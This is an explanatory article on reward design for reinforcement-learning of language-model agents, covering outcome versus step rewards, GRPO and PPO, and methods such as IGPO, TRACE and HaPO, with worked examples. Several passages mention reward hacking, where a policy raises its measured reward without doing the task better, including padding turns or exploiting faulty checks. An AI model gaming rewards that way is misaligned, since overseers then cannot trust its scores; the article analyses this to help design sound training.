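# Applying reward designs from question answering to mathematics, coding, web and robot agents

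## How agents are trained by reward, and three meanings of transfer

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task through a series of actions instead of a single reply. It issues a search query, runs a command or clicks a button, reads the result, and picks its next action. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The simplest score records only whether the attempt succeeded or failed. Researchers have also proposed many ways of scoring the steps in between, but they tested many of these only on factual questions that the agent answers with a search engine. Whether such step scores help in mathematics, coding, web navigation or robotics depends on how they work.

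### One question from start to finish

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a search agent and prints several of its attempts in full. In one, the model has to find the city and state where the singer behind a women's fragrance named Curious was born. The model's instructions are to reason whenever it gets new information, put any search query between one pair of markers, and put its final answer between another pair. When the model closes a query, the software pauses the model, runs the search, pastes the top three passages into the text and lets the model continue. The loop ends when the model answers or reaches its action limit.

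The agent first searched for the fragrance and got a passage naming Britney Spears. It then searched for her birthplace and got McComb, Mississippi. A third search, for McComb's location, was unnecessary. The agent answered "McComb, Mississippi". A program compared that string with the reference answer stored with the question (the gold answer), and the attempt scored 1. A comparison model, trained by reinforcement learning but without a search engine, guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston.

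The model being trained is the *policy*, which assigns a probability to each possible next action. A *turn* is one model response plus the observation that follows it, so in this example the first query and its passages make one turn. The complete attempt is a *trajectory*. The *state* is whatever determines what can happen next, which here is mostly the question and the text so far. For a coding agent, the state also includes files the agent has not opened, so the agent sees only part of the state when it acts.

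The 1 at the end is an *outcome reward*. A *step reward* would score an earlier step, for instance by giving the second search a point for finding the words "McComb, Mississippi" and the third search none. Jin and colleagues used no step rewards, yet their 7-billion-parameter model reached an average exact-match score of 0.431 over seven question sets, against 0.304 for a baseline that retrieves passages once and then answers. Outcome rewards are therefore a serious alternative to step rewards, at least when trajectories are this short.

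### From a score to an update

The step from scores to a better policy goes through the *policy gradient*. In words: take each action in a trajectory, find the change to the model's parameters that would make that action more likely, and move in that direction in proportion to the trajectory's reward. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write it as

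$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward that training is meant to raise, $\theta$ is the set of model parameters, $\tau$ is a trajectory, $R(\tau)$ is its reward, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. An action can be a whole response or a single token (a word or piece of a word). The two choices are equivalent because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

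The sum covers only the model's own actions. The search engine's behaviour does not depend on $\theta$, so it drops out of the derivation, and the update needs no model of the engine. In practice, though, retrieved passages sit in the same token sequence as the model's own words, and an implementation that doesn't separate them will train on both. Jin and colleagues masked the retrieved tokens out of the update. Without the mask, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 0.431 to 0.343. Anyone who applies the method to code or web pages has to mask compiler output and page text in the same way.

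With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula makes every action in a successful attempt more likely, while failed attempts produce no update. It also treats a success on an easy question the same as a success on a hard one. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, roughly what the policy would typically get from the same position. The difference, called the *advantage*, is positive for an action that did better than usual and negative for one that did worse. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates less noisy. Algorithms differ mainly in how they calculate the baseline.

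Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to estimate at every token position how much reward is still to come. Suppose, for illustration, that the critic estimates a 0.4 chance of success before the search for Britney Spears's birthplace and 0.9 once the passage arrives. In the simplest version of the calculation, that query has an advantage of 0.5. The pointless third search leaves the estimate unchanged, so its advantage is about zero. PPO also clips its updates, so once the probability of a token has moved a set distance in the favoured direction, moving it further does not improve the objective.

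A good critic would therefore distinguish useful turns from useless ones without step rewards, but good critics are hard to obtain. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives two reasons for dropping the critic. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and compute, and it has to learn a value for every token when only the last token receives a score.

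GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same task and uses the group's average as the baseline. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts. Take four attempts with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5, so the differences from it are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Each squared difference is 0.25, their average is 0.25, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.5. Dividing gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. This follows the definition in Shen and colleagues, which averages over all $G$ attempts; code that divides by $G-1$ would give about ±0.87 instead. If only one of the four had succeeded, it would have received +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all four had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the group would teach the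 policy nothing, one of several hazards of normalising within groups.

GRPO then assigns each attempt's advantage to every token in that attempt. If the Curious trajectory had been one of the two successes in the group above, every token in its three searches would have received +1, including those in the search that served no purpose.

Training can also penalize good steps in failed attempts. In another example from Jin and colleagues, the agent had to give the title of Weezer's debut album. Its first search returned a passage describing the self-titled debut, "often referred to as" The Blue Album. The agent answered "Weezer" and scored 0 because the gold answer was "The Blue Album". Jin and colleagues list this among cases where the agent breaks a problem down badly or irrelevant passages mislead it. That seems harsh, since the passage was relevant and the album is self-titled. A GRPO update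 with a negative advantage would make the agent less likely to repeat its search query, even though the query was good.

The same experiments give mixed evidence on whether PPO's finer credit assignment improves results. Jin and colleagues trained four models with each algorithm. GRPO scored slightly higher on three of them, but PPO scored well ahead on the 7-billion-parameter base model, 0.431 to 0.350. They prefer PPO because GRPO's reward collapsed in long runs.

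GRPO can also use step rewards. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant in which a trained *process reward model* scores each step of a solution. The algorithm normalises these scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. On two mathematics benchmarks, this variant beat GRPO with only a final score. However, extra rewards can change which behaviour scores best overall. Potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in a measure of progress, is meant to avoid this.

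### Fifty turns, one score

The *credit assignment problem* is to work out which steps of a trajectory caused its success or failure, and it gets harder as trajectories get longer. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information. For the Curious question, that bit is the only feedback on three searches and an answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, puts a typical attempt to repair a code repository at 20 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more.

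Suppose an attempt has 50 turns and only the choice at turn 12 affects the result. The other 49 choices appear about equally often in successes and failures, so over enough attempts their updates cancel out, while the updates to turn 12 add up. The outcome reward is therefore right on average. But in a group of four attempts almost nothing cancels, and the combined update consists mostly of noise from turns that made no difference. In Zhang's example, a wrong tool call at turn 3 causes dozens of correct actions after it to receive the same penalty.

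Zhang argues that no universal multiplier describes how much worse this gets with length, because the noise also depends on the baseline, on how the effects of different actions correlate, and on which trajectories the policy produces. The survey cites some evidence of trouble in practice, from experiments in which agents that learned from a single end-of-episode score settled into repetitive, safe behaviour. A final score also cannot separate a bad decision from a sensible one that the agent made with too little information, such as a search that was worth trying but found nothing.

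Zhang's survey counts 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 whose main purpose is to assign credit more finely within trajectories. Step rewards are one way to do this.

### Where researchers test these methods

Four kinds of test environment come up again and again.

- Multi-hop question answering uses questions that no single document settles, like the one about the fragrance. The best-known collection is HotpotQA, in which Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, gathered about 113,000 questions based on Wikipedia. They also labelled the sentences that support each answer, which gives a program something to check besides the answer itself.
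- ALFWorld, from Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, turns household chores into a text game. The agent has to find an object, perhaps heat, cool or clean it, and put it in the right place, using commands such as going to the fridge or opening it. There are six types of task, and one command can stand for many small robot movements.
- WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, which Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built to test agents that search, click and buy. The reward comes once, at the purchase, and lies between 0 and 1. Take an instruction for waterproof, soft-soled sneakers in black and blue under 90 dollars. It sets four conditions: two attributes, one option and the price. A hard-soled pair that meets the other three earns 3/4, provided that it counts as the right type of product. Only a full 1 counts as success. This is still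 an outcome reward, even though it gives partial marks.
- SWE-bench asks an agent to repair real software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected 2,294 problems from 12 Python code repositories. Each comes with at least one test that failed before the human fix and passed after it, plus a median of 51 other tests that check whether existing functions still work. A repair counts only if all of them pass.

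For ALFWorld and WebShop, Zhang gives 5 to 20 turns as typical, so they sit between a multi-hop question and a code repair.

Many coding results use SWE-bench Verified, which *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), a paper on a software-repair agent, describes as a human-curated subset of 500 tasks with clearer problem statements and reliable tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) questions the benchmark's reliability, citing flawed tests and leakage of the tasks into training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but five months later its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. When developers train on such tests, these faults distort both the reward and the measure of success.

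### What "the reward transfers" can mean

The claim that a reward design transfers from question answering to another domain, such as coding, can mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

In one sense of transfer, the recipe still works after someone rebuilds it for the new task. Search-R1 is an example. Jin and colleagues took a recipe that the company DeepSeek had used for reasoning without tools, reinforcement learning on correct final answers, and rebuilt it for search. They added the search loop and the mask on retrieved text, and they dropped a reward for correct formatting because their model already followed the format. They reused only the design, applying it to pre-trained Qwen2.5 models that they trained further on question-answering data. To test whether a step reward transfers in this sense, researchers train two agents on the new task, one with the rebuilt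 step reward and one without, and compare them.

Another claim is that a reward model trained on one task gives useful scores on another. This applies only to rewards with a trained part, since an exact-match check has no parameters to carry over. Shen and colleagues write that trained reward models do transfer across tasks, but that they may lead to reward hacking, where the policy raises its measured reward without doing the task any better. A reward model may become inadequate even on the task it was trained for, and scoring a different task is more demanding. *DeepSeekMath* includes a training scheme that keeps updating the reward model because an old one may no longer be good enough to supervise a policy that has since changed.

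The remaining claim is that an agent trained with the reward in one setting will perform better in another. Jin and colleagues trained an agent on two question sets and tested it on those and five others. Yao and colleagues took agents from their simulated shop to amazon.com and ebay.com. Shridhar and colleagues took an agent that had learned household tasks in text and ran it in a visual simulator, where its success rate on familiar kinds of task fell from 40% to 19%. That agent learned by imitating expert demonstrations, without any reward, so an agent's success in a new setting is not by itself evidence for the reward that trained it. Testing the claim requires comparing the agent with an otherwise identical one trained with only the outcome reward.

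Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, a step reward might give a point whenever a retrieved passage contains the gold answer. This reward would not work unchanged for the chore of putting a hot potato on the countertop, because that chore has no gold answer. A designer could still adapt the idea by giving a point for heating the potato. An agent trained with the original reward might also do better at the chore if it had learned a habit of reading each observation before acting.

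## Step rewards designed for question answering

Some question-answering datasets store a gold answer for every question, along with the documents that support the answer or the chain of people, places and works that leads to it. Reward designers have used all of this information, and their designs differ in how much of it they need and how much work they add to training.

### Partial credit for the final answer

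The least demanding design needs only the gold answer and uses it once, at the end. Search-R1, the 2025 agent from the Curious example, trained this way, with 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. The usual alternative is F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. If $P$ is the share of the agent's words that also occur in the gold answer, and $R$ is the share of the gold answer's words that the agent gave, then

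$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives exact match and F1 as examples of scores for the final answer.

The gold answer to the Curious question was "McComb, Mississippi". The answer "McComb" has $P = 1$ and $R = 1/2$, so its F1 score is 2/3. "Jackson, Mississippi" scores 1/2, although it names the wrong city, and "Houston" scores 0. Exact match gives all three answers 0, so a GRPO group of these three attempts would produce no update. F1 would make "McComb" more likely and "Houston" less likely, but it would also make "Jackson, Mississippi" more likely, because its score of 0.5 is above the group's average of 0.39.

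In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) tested whether partial credit helps. They trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each need two to four linked facts, and varied only the reward. The three rewards were exact match, F1, and F1 with a floor, which gave 0.1 to a well-formed answer that shared no word with the gold answer. They ran each version with three random seeds and measured exact match on seven question sets, where the untrained model averaged 0.092.

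The denser rewards outperformed exact match, even though exact match was also the measure of success. Within the first 180 training steps, which all nine runs completed, the best checkpoints averaged 0.305 with F1, 0.307 with F1 and the floor, and 0.271 with exact match. Training with exact match gave the lowest score for every seed.

The evidence is suggestive rather than firm. By the paper's calculation, a reward picked in advance would come last for all three seeds by chance 1 time in 27. When the longer runs were counted in full, exact match came last for only two seeds. The paper also cites an experiment with larger models that had the opposite result, because the model trained on plain F1 stopped giving final answers. All three rewards score only the final answer, so the study supports denser outcome rewards but doesn't test step rewards.

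Jayadas and colleagues suspect that exact match too often gives every attempt in a group a 0, but they did not log how rewards varied within groups. On multi-hop questions, 22.8% of attempts by the exact-match models ended without an answer, compared with 12.7% with F1 and 5.0% with F1 and the floor. Among attempts that finished after two searches, the exact-match models were the most accurate by a small margin. Exact match gives a wrong answer the same 0 as no answer, so it does little to train the model to finish.

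The floor also made the training curves misleading. On one seed, the version with the floor reached the highest training reward of the three but the lowest rate of exact matches during training, because well-formed wrong answers still earned 0.1. Comparing reward designs therefore requires a separate measure of success that is the same for all of them.

### Credit for finding the evidence

Partial credit for words does nothing for the agent that answered "Weezer" when the gold answer was "The Blue Album". The two share no words, so F1 is 0 as well, although the agent's search had found the right passage. Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026), in *S3-R1*, reward the search directly, using datasets that list the supporting documents for each question. Their reward is

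$$R = \frac{R_{\text{EM}} + R_{\text{Recall}}}{2}$$

where $R_{\text{EM}}$ is 1 for an exact match and $R_{\text{Recall}}$ is the fraction of the supporting documents that the agent retrieved at any point in the attempt. Suppose a question has two supporting documents. An agent that finds both and answers wrongly scores 0.5, and one that finds a single document and answers wrongly scores 0.25. An agent that answers correctly from memory, without finding either, also scores 0.5.

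This reward is still one number per attempt. It can differ between failed attempts, but GRPO gives every turn within an attempt the same credit.

Goel and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MuSiQue and compared it with Search-R1. On HotpotQA, their model scored 0.441 on exact match, compared with 0.298 for Search-R1, and found 72.1% of the supporting documents, compared with 56.3%. They also changed the clipping limits and capped the penalty for negative advantages, and they ran no experiment that isolates the effect of the reward. Adding synthetic training questions raised exact match to 0.483.

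A separate reward for each turn needs a measurement after each turn. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Architectures*, get one by making the model write a draft answer every time it has searched. Their system, M-ASK, splits the work into five roles: planning, searching, summarising the results, updating a set of notes, and answering. A single 7-billion-parameter model plays all five under different instructions. The reward for turn $t$ is the change in F1 between successive drafts:

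$$r_t = F_1(a_t, y) - F_1(a_{t-1}, y)$$

where $a_t$ is the draft after turn $t$ and $y$ is the gold answer. Suppose the drafts on the Curious question were "Houston", then "Louisiana", then "McComb", then "McComb, Mississippi". Their F1 scores are 0, 0, 0.67 and 1, so the three turns earn 0, 0.67 and 0.33. The first search earns nothing, although the agent could not have looked up Britney Spears's birthplace without first learning her name. M-ASK's training partly corrects for this. It uses PPO on the discounted sum of later rewards, so some of the 0.67 flows back to the first search.

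The searching, summarising and updating roles share this reward, while the planning and answering roles receive the F1 score of their own answers. Ending the search earns 0, which is more than another search earns if it makes the draft worse. The method needs no labels beyond the gold answer, but it has to generate an extra answer at every turn during training.

To test the turn rewards, Chen and colleagues trained the same system with only the F1 score of the final answer, shared by all roles. Average F1 fell by 3.91 points on three single-hop question sets and by 15.23 points on four multi-hop sets, as expected if credit assignment gets harder with more searches. These drops overstate what turn rewards would add to an ordinary search agent. Without turn rewards, M-ASK averaged about 28.5 on the multi-hop sets, while Chen and colleagues measured 35.6 for Search-R1, which also trains on a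 final score alone. A system with five roles seems to depend on turn rewards more than a single agent does. The full M-ASK beat Search-R1 by 8 points on these sets, and some of that gain must come from other differences between the two systems.

The same caution applies to M-ASK's stability. Search-R1's performance had collapsed to near zero by step 1,000 in nine of ten runs, while M-ASK's had not collapsed in any of its ten. But M-ASK also produces much shorter outputs and filters its search results, and either difference could make training more stable.

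HaPO (Hop-Anchored Policy Optimization) needs the most stored information: the full chain of entities that leads to the answer. Jiao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) designed it in *SearchEyes* for agents that search with both images and text. They generate questions by walking through a network of linked facts, so they know the chain for every question. Each document in their search collection describes exactly one entity, so a program can record when an attempt first retrieves each entity in the chain.

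HaPO gives no points for finding an entity. It changes which attempts the algorithm compares. For each gold entity, it takes the attempts that retrieved it and works out their advantages relative to one another:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{hop}} = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ answered correctly and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{R}_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcomes among attempts that found entity $k$. Each token from the turn that found the entity onward gets an advantage of 0.3 times the ordinary GRPO advantage plus 0.7 times this one. Earlier tokens keep the GRPO advantage, and a later entity in the chain replaces an earlier one.

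Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. GRPO gives each success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Suppose also that four of the attempts, including both successes, found a certain entity. Within those four, the advantages are +1 and −1. Blending these with the GRPO values gives a success +1.22 and a failure −0.87 from the point where the entity was found. These failures get a larger penalty than under GRPO alone because half of the attempts that got that far succeeded. The turn that retrieved the entity counts as part of the later stretch, so in a failed attempt it also gets −0.87, even though the search was good. Starting the stretch one turn later would avoid this.

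With a 9-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on four visual question sets was 57.8 for GRPO and 61.8 for full HaPO. Removing the comparison by entity lowered HaPO's accuracy to 59.1, so 2.7 of the 4 points depend on that comparison. The rest comes from other changes, such as ignoring the part of an attempt that follows repeated tool errors. GiGPO, which compares attempts that pass through an identical state, scored 58.5.

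### How probable the gold answer has become

The remaining designs use a language model to measure how probable the gold answer is after each turn. A program appends the answer to the text so far and records the probability that the model assigns to it. The model does not have to write anything, and the agent never sees the appended answer. These designs need neither supporting documents nor a chain of entities.

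Wang et al., in *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* (IGPO), use the policy itself for this measurement. If $p_t$ is the probability that the policy gives the gold answer after turn $t$, the turn's reward is the rise in that probability:

$$r_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$$

IGPO combines these turn rewards with the score for the final answer. The probability is a finer measure than the F1 of M-ASK's drafts. If a search raises the probability of "McComb, Mississippi" from 1% to 10%, IGPO gives the turn a reward of 0.09, but the model's draft answer may still be "Houston", in which case F1 doesn't change.

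*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* identifies two problems that its turn rewards should solve. The first is credit assignment, and the second is that GRPO has nothing to compare when every attempt in a group gets the same outcome reward. Two failed attempts will rarely have raised the answer's probability by the same amount, so their turn rewards still differ. Wang et al. report that their method is more accurate than the baselines, both on the kinds of question they trained on and on others.

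Because the policy changes during training, measuring with it can give the same passage one reward at step 10 and another at step 500. Once the policy has memorized an answer, $p_t$ is high from the start and no search can raise it much. *CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) and *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore measure with a frozen copy of the model from before training.

TRACE also changes the scale. It starts from the average log-probability of the gold answer's tokens under the frozen model. Write $S_t$ for the text after $t$ turns, $y^*$ for the gold answer and $|y^*|$ for its number of tokens:

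$$\bar{\ell}_t = \frac{1}{|y^*|} \sum_{j} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*_j \mid S_t, y^*_{<j})$$

This number is at most 0, and it equals 0 when the model is certain of the answer. The distance still to go is the *remaining gap*,

$$d_t = -\bar{\ell}_t + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$, set to 0.1 in training, keeps the gap from reaching zero. The value of a state is $V(S_t) = \log(d_0/d_t)$, and the reward for turn $t$ is the change in value:

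$$\delta_t = V(S_t) - V(S_{t-1}) = \log \frac{d_{t-1}}{d_t}$$

Suppose the remaining gap is 5.0 before the first search and 5.0, 2.5 and 0.5 after the three searches that follow. The average token of the gold answer then has a probability of about 0.7% at first and after the first search, 9% after the second and 67% after the third. The rewards are

- $\log(5.0/5.0) = 0$ for the first search, which changed nothing
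- $\log(5.0/2.5) = 0.69$ for the second, which halved the gap
- $\log(2.5/0.5) = 1.61$ for the third, which cut it to a fifth.

The gap fell from 5.0 to 0.5, so the step rewards add up to $\log(5.0/0.5) = \log 10 \approx 2.30$. The intermediate gaps cancel in the sum, so an agent cannot raise its total by adding searches that don't change the gap or by splitting one discovery over several turns.

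This formula gives the first search zero, whether it was useless or returned the list of links from which the agent opened the decisive page. TRACE therefore gives each turn a weighted average of its own reward and the next two, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. In the example, the three turns get 0.65, 1.10 and 1.61. A search that led to the right page now gets credit, but a useless search that happened to come just before a good one gets the same 0.65. The averaged rewards also no longer add up to exactly $\log 10$, so the guarantee against padding holds only for the one-turn rewards.

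Two more steps turn these credits into advantages. The last three turns also receive a share of the attempt's GRPO advantage: 1.6 times that advantage for the last turn, and a further factor of 0.8 for each turn before it. TRACE then multiplies the result by 0.2 and adds it to the GRPO advantage itself. For the three searches in the example, the final advantages are:

| Case | GRPO advantage | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 |
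|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeds, others fail | +1 | +1.33 | +1.48 | +1.64 |
| Attempt fails, others succeed | −1 | −1.07 | −1.04 | −1.00 |
| Every attempt in the group fails | 0 | +0.13 | +0.22 | +0.32 |

Tao and colleagues motivate TRACE with failed attempts that contain useful searches. The middle row shows that, at their settings, TRACE hardly reduces the penalty on such searches when other attempts succeed. A search that raised the answer's probability from 9% to 67% still gets −1.00. TRACE makes a larger difference in the last row, where GRPO alone would make no update and TRACE reinforces all three searches, the best one most.

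### TRACE on long searches

Tao and colleagues considered ordinary multi-hop questions too short for a test, since a strong agent can answer many of them by searching once and opening one page. They generated harder questions from a fixed collection of documents, each requiring at least two irreplaceable documents. The agent could search, open a page or find a phrase on it, for up to 60 turns. The main test was BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions with its own fixed document collection. All versions had the same training questions, tools and outcome reward.

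| Model | Untrained | GRPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.2 | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.4 | 36.4 | 42.6 |

TRACE added about 6 points to GRPO at both model sizes. The outcome reward alone had already added 23 and 28 points, about four-fifths of the total improvement. TRACE also beat GRPO at both sizes on three further benchmarks that use the live web. Averaged over all four, its lead was 4.5 points for the smaller model and 5.6 for the larger. The larger model also learned faster with TRACE, scoring higher on BrowseComp-Plus after 160 steps than it did after 200 steps with only the outcome reward.

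Two attempts show how rewards differ between turns. In one, the agent had to find the earlier name of the company behind a time-series database. After its first search, it made four calls that earned almost nothing or negative rewards. It then rephrased its query and got a result stating that Errplane had become InfluxData. That search earned 5.44, and no other turn in that attempt earned more than 1.18. In the other attempt, which failed, the agent had to count how many of three women shared a certain surname. It looked for "Bush" on an incomplete page, got no matches and eventually answered 0 instead of 2. That call earned −4.05, but GRPO would have given it the same advantage as the attempt's first search, which had earned 2.31.

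The choice of scale also affected results. Tao and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model with three forms of turn reward. The middle columns of this table show the reward each form gives to the three searches from the worked example, and the last column shows the trained model's score on BrowseComp-Plus.

| Turn reward | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | – | – | – | 30.0 |
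| Rise in log-probability | 0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 32.4 |
| Rise divided by the remaining gap | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 34.6 |
| Log-ratio | 0 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 35.5 |

The plain rise in log-probability gives the second search more credit than the third, although the third took the answer from unlikely to likely. Dividing by the remaining gap corrects the order, but the total reward then depends on the intermediate steps. Reducing the gap from 5.0 to 0.5 in one search would earn 0.9, while stopping at 2.5 along the way would earn 1.3, so the agent gains by spreading a discovery over two turns. The log-ratio avoids both problems. However, it scores only 0.9 points higher than the divided form, and each of these ablation scores comes from a single training run. Tao and colleagues advise treating small differences only as a sign of direction. The 2.4-point difference between GRPO and the plainest turn reward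 may not be reliable either.

When Tao and colleagues increased the weight on the turn rewards, the score rose from 33.6 to 35.6, then fell to 34.5 and 31.1. The weights in this test start at 1, while their main settings use 0.2, so the results show how the score changes with the weight but not which weight to use. The look-ahead also worked best at moderate settings, which scored 34.7 and 35.6. The longest look-ahead scored 28.9, below GRPO without any turn rewards.

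The choice of frozen measuring model made little difference in the ablations. A copy from step 200 of training gave 36.1, and the copy from before training gave 35.6. The comparison doesn't include a measuring model that changes throughout the run, as IGPO's does, so it doesn't show whether freezing the model matters.

### Whether a rise in probability goes with success

A turn reward of this kind is useful only if attempts that raise the gold answer's probability also tend to succeed. Dou checked this with CIGPO, a method for an agent that answers HotpotQA questions by choosing which documents to read from a small fixed set. Each turn's reward is the plain rise in the gold answer's log-probability under a frozen model. Dou added up these rises over 3,972 attempts and grouped the attempts by result:

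| Result | Attempts | Mean total rise | Mean turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (F1 above 0.5) | 1,811 | 4.06 | 1.5 |
| Partly correct | 390 | 3.28 | 1.4 |
| Wrong | 1,251 | 2.10 | 1.3 |
| Broken format | 520 | 2.97 | 2.0 |

The rewards rank well-formed answers in the right order, but attempts with a broken format received more reward than wrong answers despite scoring zero. This may be because they took more turns. Dou suggests leaving malformed turns out of the calculation.

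Dou also points out that easy questions alone could produce this pattern, if they lead to both larger rises and more correct answers. During training, GRPO compares attempts at the same question, so showing that the reward separates good attempts from bad ones would require the same table within questions. Tao and colleagues ran a similar check on 830 attempts and found a correlation of 0.71 between the total log-ratio reward and success, against 0.60 for the plain rise in log-probability. This supports their choice of scale, but their check also mixes easy and hard questions.

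CIGPO's turn rewards may also help prevent training from collapsing, even if they don't credit exactly the right turn. After 50 steps, a 3-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 0.430 with GRPO and 0.429 with CIGPO. Training with GRPO then collapsed. By step 150, every output broke the required format and received the same penalty of −2, so all advantages were zero and the model could not recover. With CIGPO, the model kept improving and reached 0.518 by step 200. The turn rewards varied even when the final scores did not, and Dou thinks a simpler signal with enough variation might have worked as well. The experiment used one run per method and groups of only two attempts, which makes ties common. A larger group might have prevented the collapse without turn rewards.

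Between steps 100 and 200, CIGPO's F1 rose while its exact-match score fell from 0.242 to 0.150. The final-answer reward in these runs was F1, so an answer with some of the right words, like "Jackson, Mississippi", still earned credit.

Other researchers have changed what the probability measures or which model supplies it. In *TIPS*, Xie et al. use a teacher model and reward shaping meant to leave the best policy unchanged. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they report average exact match 11.8% higher than with PPO. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* groups the model's possible answers by meaning, treating two answers as the same if each implies the other. It reports consistent gains across tests that include seven question-answering benchmarks and MATH500, a set of mathematics problems.

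*InfoPO* relies least on the gold answer. It trains agents that must ask users for missing details, and it credits a turn when the user's reply measurably changes what the agent does next. A program can calculate this credit without a gold answer, but a turn can earn it even when the reply makes the agent's plan worse.

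## What these rewards assume about a task

Wang et al. introduced IGPO, which rewards a search for making the gold answer more probable, in a 2025 paper whose title ended "for Multi-Turn LLM Agents". The title of the 2026 conference version ends "Multi-Turn Search Agents". The subtitle of *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*, which presents a related method called IGRPO, also changed from "LLM Agents" to "Search Agents" in the later version (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The narrower titles fit the evidence, since both methods were tested only on question answering with a search tool. Wang et al. also concede that IGPO's need for gold answers limits its use in open-ended settings, and they leave tasks beyond search to future work.

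Search-based question answering has six convenient properties, and the rewards depend on them to different degrees. Before training with one of these rewards on another task, a designer can check whether the task has each property.

### A program can check the result

All the step-reward designs described so far also rely on a score for the final answer. In question answering, this score comes from a string comparison, which takes little enough compute to run on every attempt and is usually right.

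The outcome reward matters even when the turn rewards are good. Wang et al. trained models on the F1 score of the final answer alone, on the turn rewards alone, and on both. The table gives average F1 over seven question sets.

| Model size | Final score only | Turn rewards only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 32.3 | 34.4 | 47.6 |
| 7 billion parameters | 51.9 | 52.8 | 58.7 |

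Wang et al. take the middle column as evidence that their turn rewards are not open to reward hacking, because training on them alone did not collapse. But those turn rewards also came from the gold answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks where nobody can check the result.

If the automatic check is faulty, the training reward will keep rising while the work gets no better. To test for this before training, a designer can grade a sample of attempts by hand and compare those grades with the check's. The sample should include correct results that the agent reached in unusual ways, since the check is likely to mark those wrong.

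### The reference answer is short and nearly unique

F1, M-ASK's draft answers, IGPO and TRACE all rely on the correct answer being short and almost unique, as "McComb, Mississippi" is for the Curious question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that IGRPO is hard to apply to tasks with many valid responses because it depends on a reference answer. Tao and colleagues say the same of TRACE. For a coding agent that has to produce a patch across several files, they say it is unclear whether the probability of the reference patch would still measure progress. The newer *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) extends the setting to questions with images, but it still pairs every question with a gold answer.

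Long references cause trouble because TRACE averages over all their tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that a reference patch has 400 tokens, of which five contain the actual fix. The frozen model gives each of those five a log-probability of −5 and each of the other 395, which are routine code, −0.2, so the average is −0.26. When the agent finds the bug, the log-probability of each of the five tokens rises to −0.5, but the average rises only to −0.204. Under TRACE's log-ratio formula, finding the bug earns a reward of 0.17. If the reference had contained only those five tokens, it would have earned 2.14.

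Now suppose the agent opens an unrelated file in the same coding style, and the routine tokens rise from −0.2 to −0.1. The agent earns 0.32, almost twice the reward for finding the bug.

A separate problem is that a task can have more than one correct solution. Two programmers can fix the same bug in different files, and an agent that has settled on one fix may assign a lower probability to the other. If the other fix is the stored patch, TRACE will then give negative rewards for correct work. The symptom would be successful attempts with low or negative total rewards. A designer can check for this problem by collecting several correct solutions to one task and scoring them all against the same reference.

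### Progress shows partway through

A step reward needs a visible difference between a half-finished attempt that is going well and one that is not. In a search task, the difference is in the text, because the passages the agent has found stay there. During a training run with IGPO, Zhang and colleagues compared how much the gold answer's probability had risen by each turn in attempts that later succeeded and in attempts that later failed. It had risen much more in the successful attempts, even before they reached an answer. Easy questions could account for some of this gap, as in the similar checks on CIGPO and TRACE.

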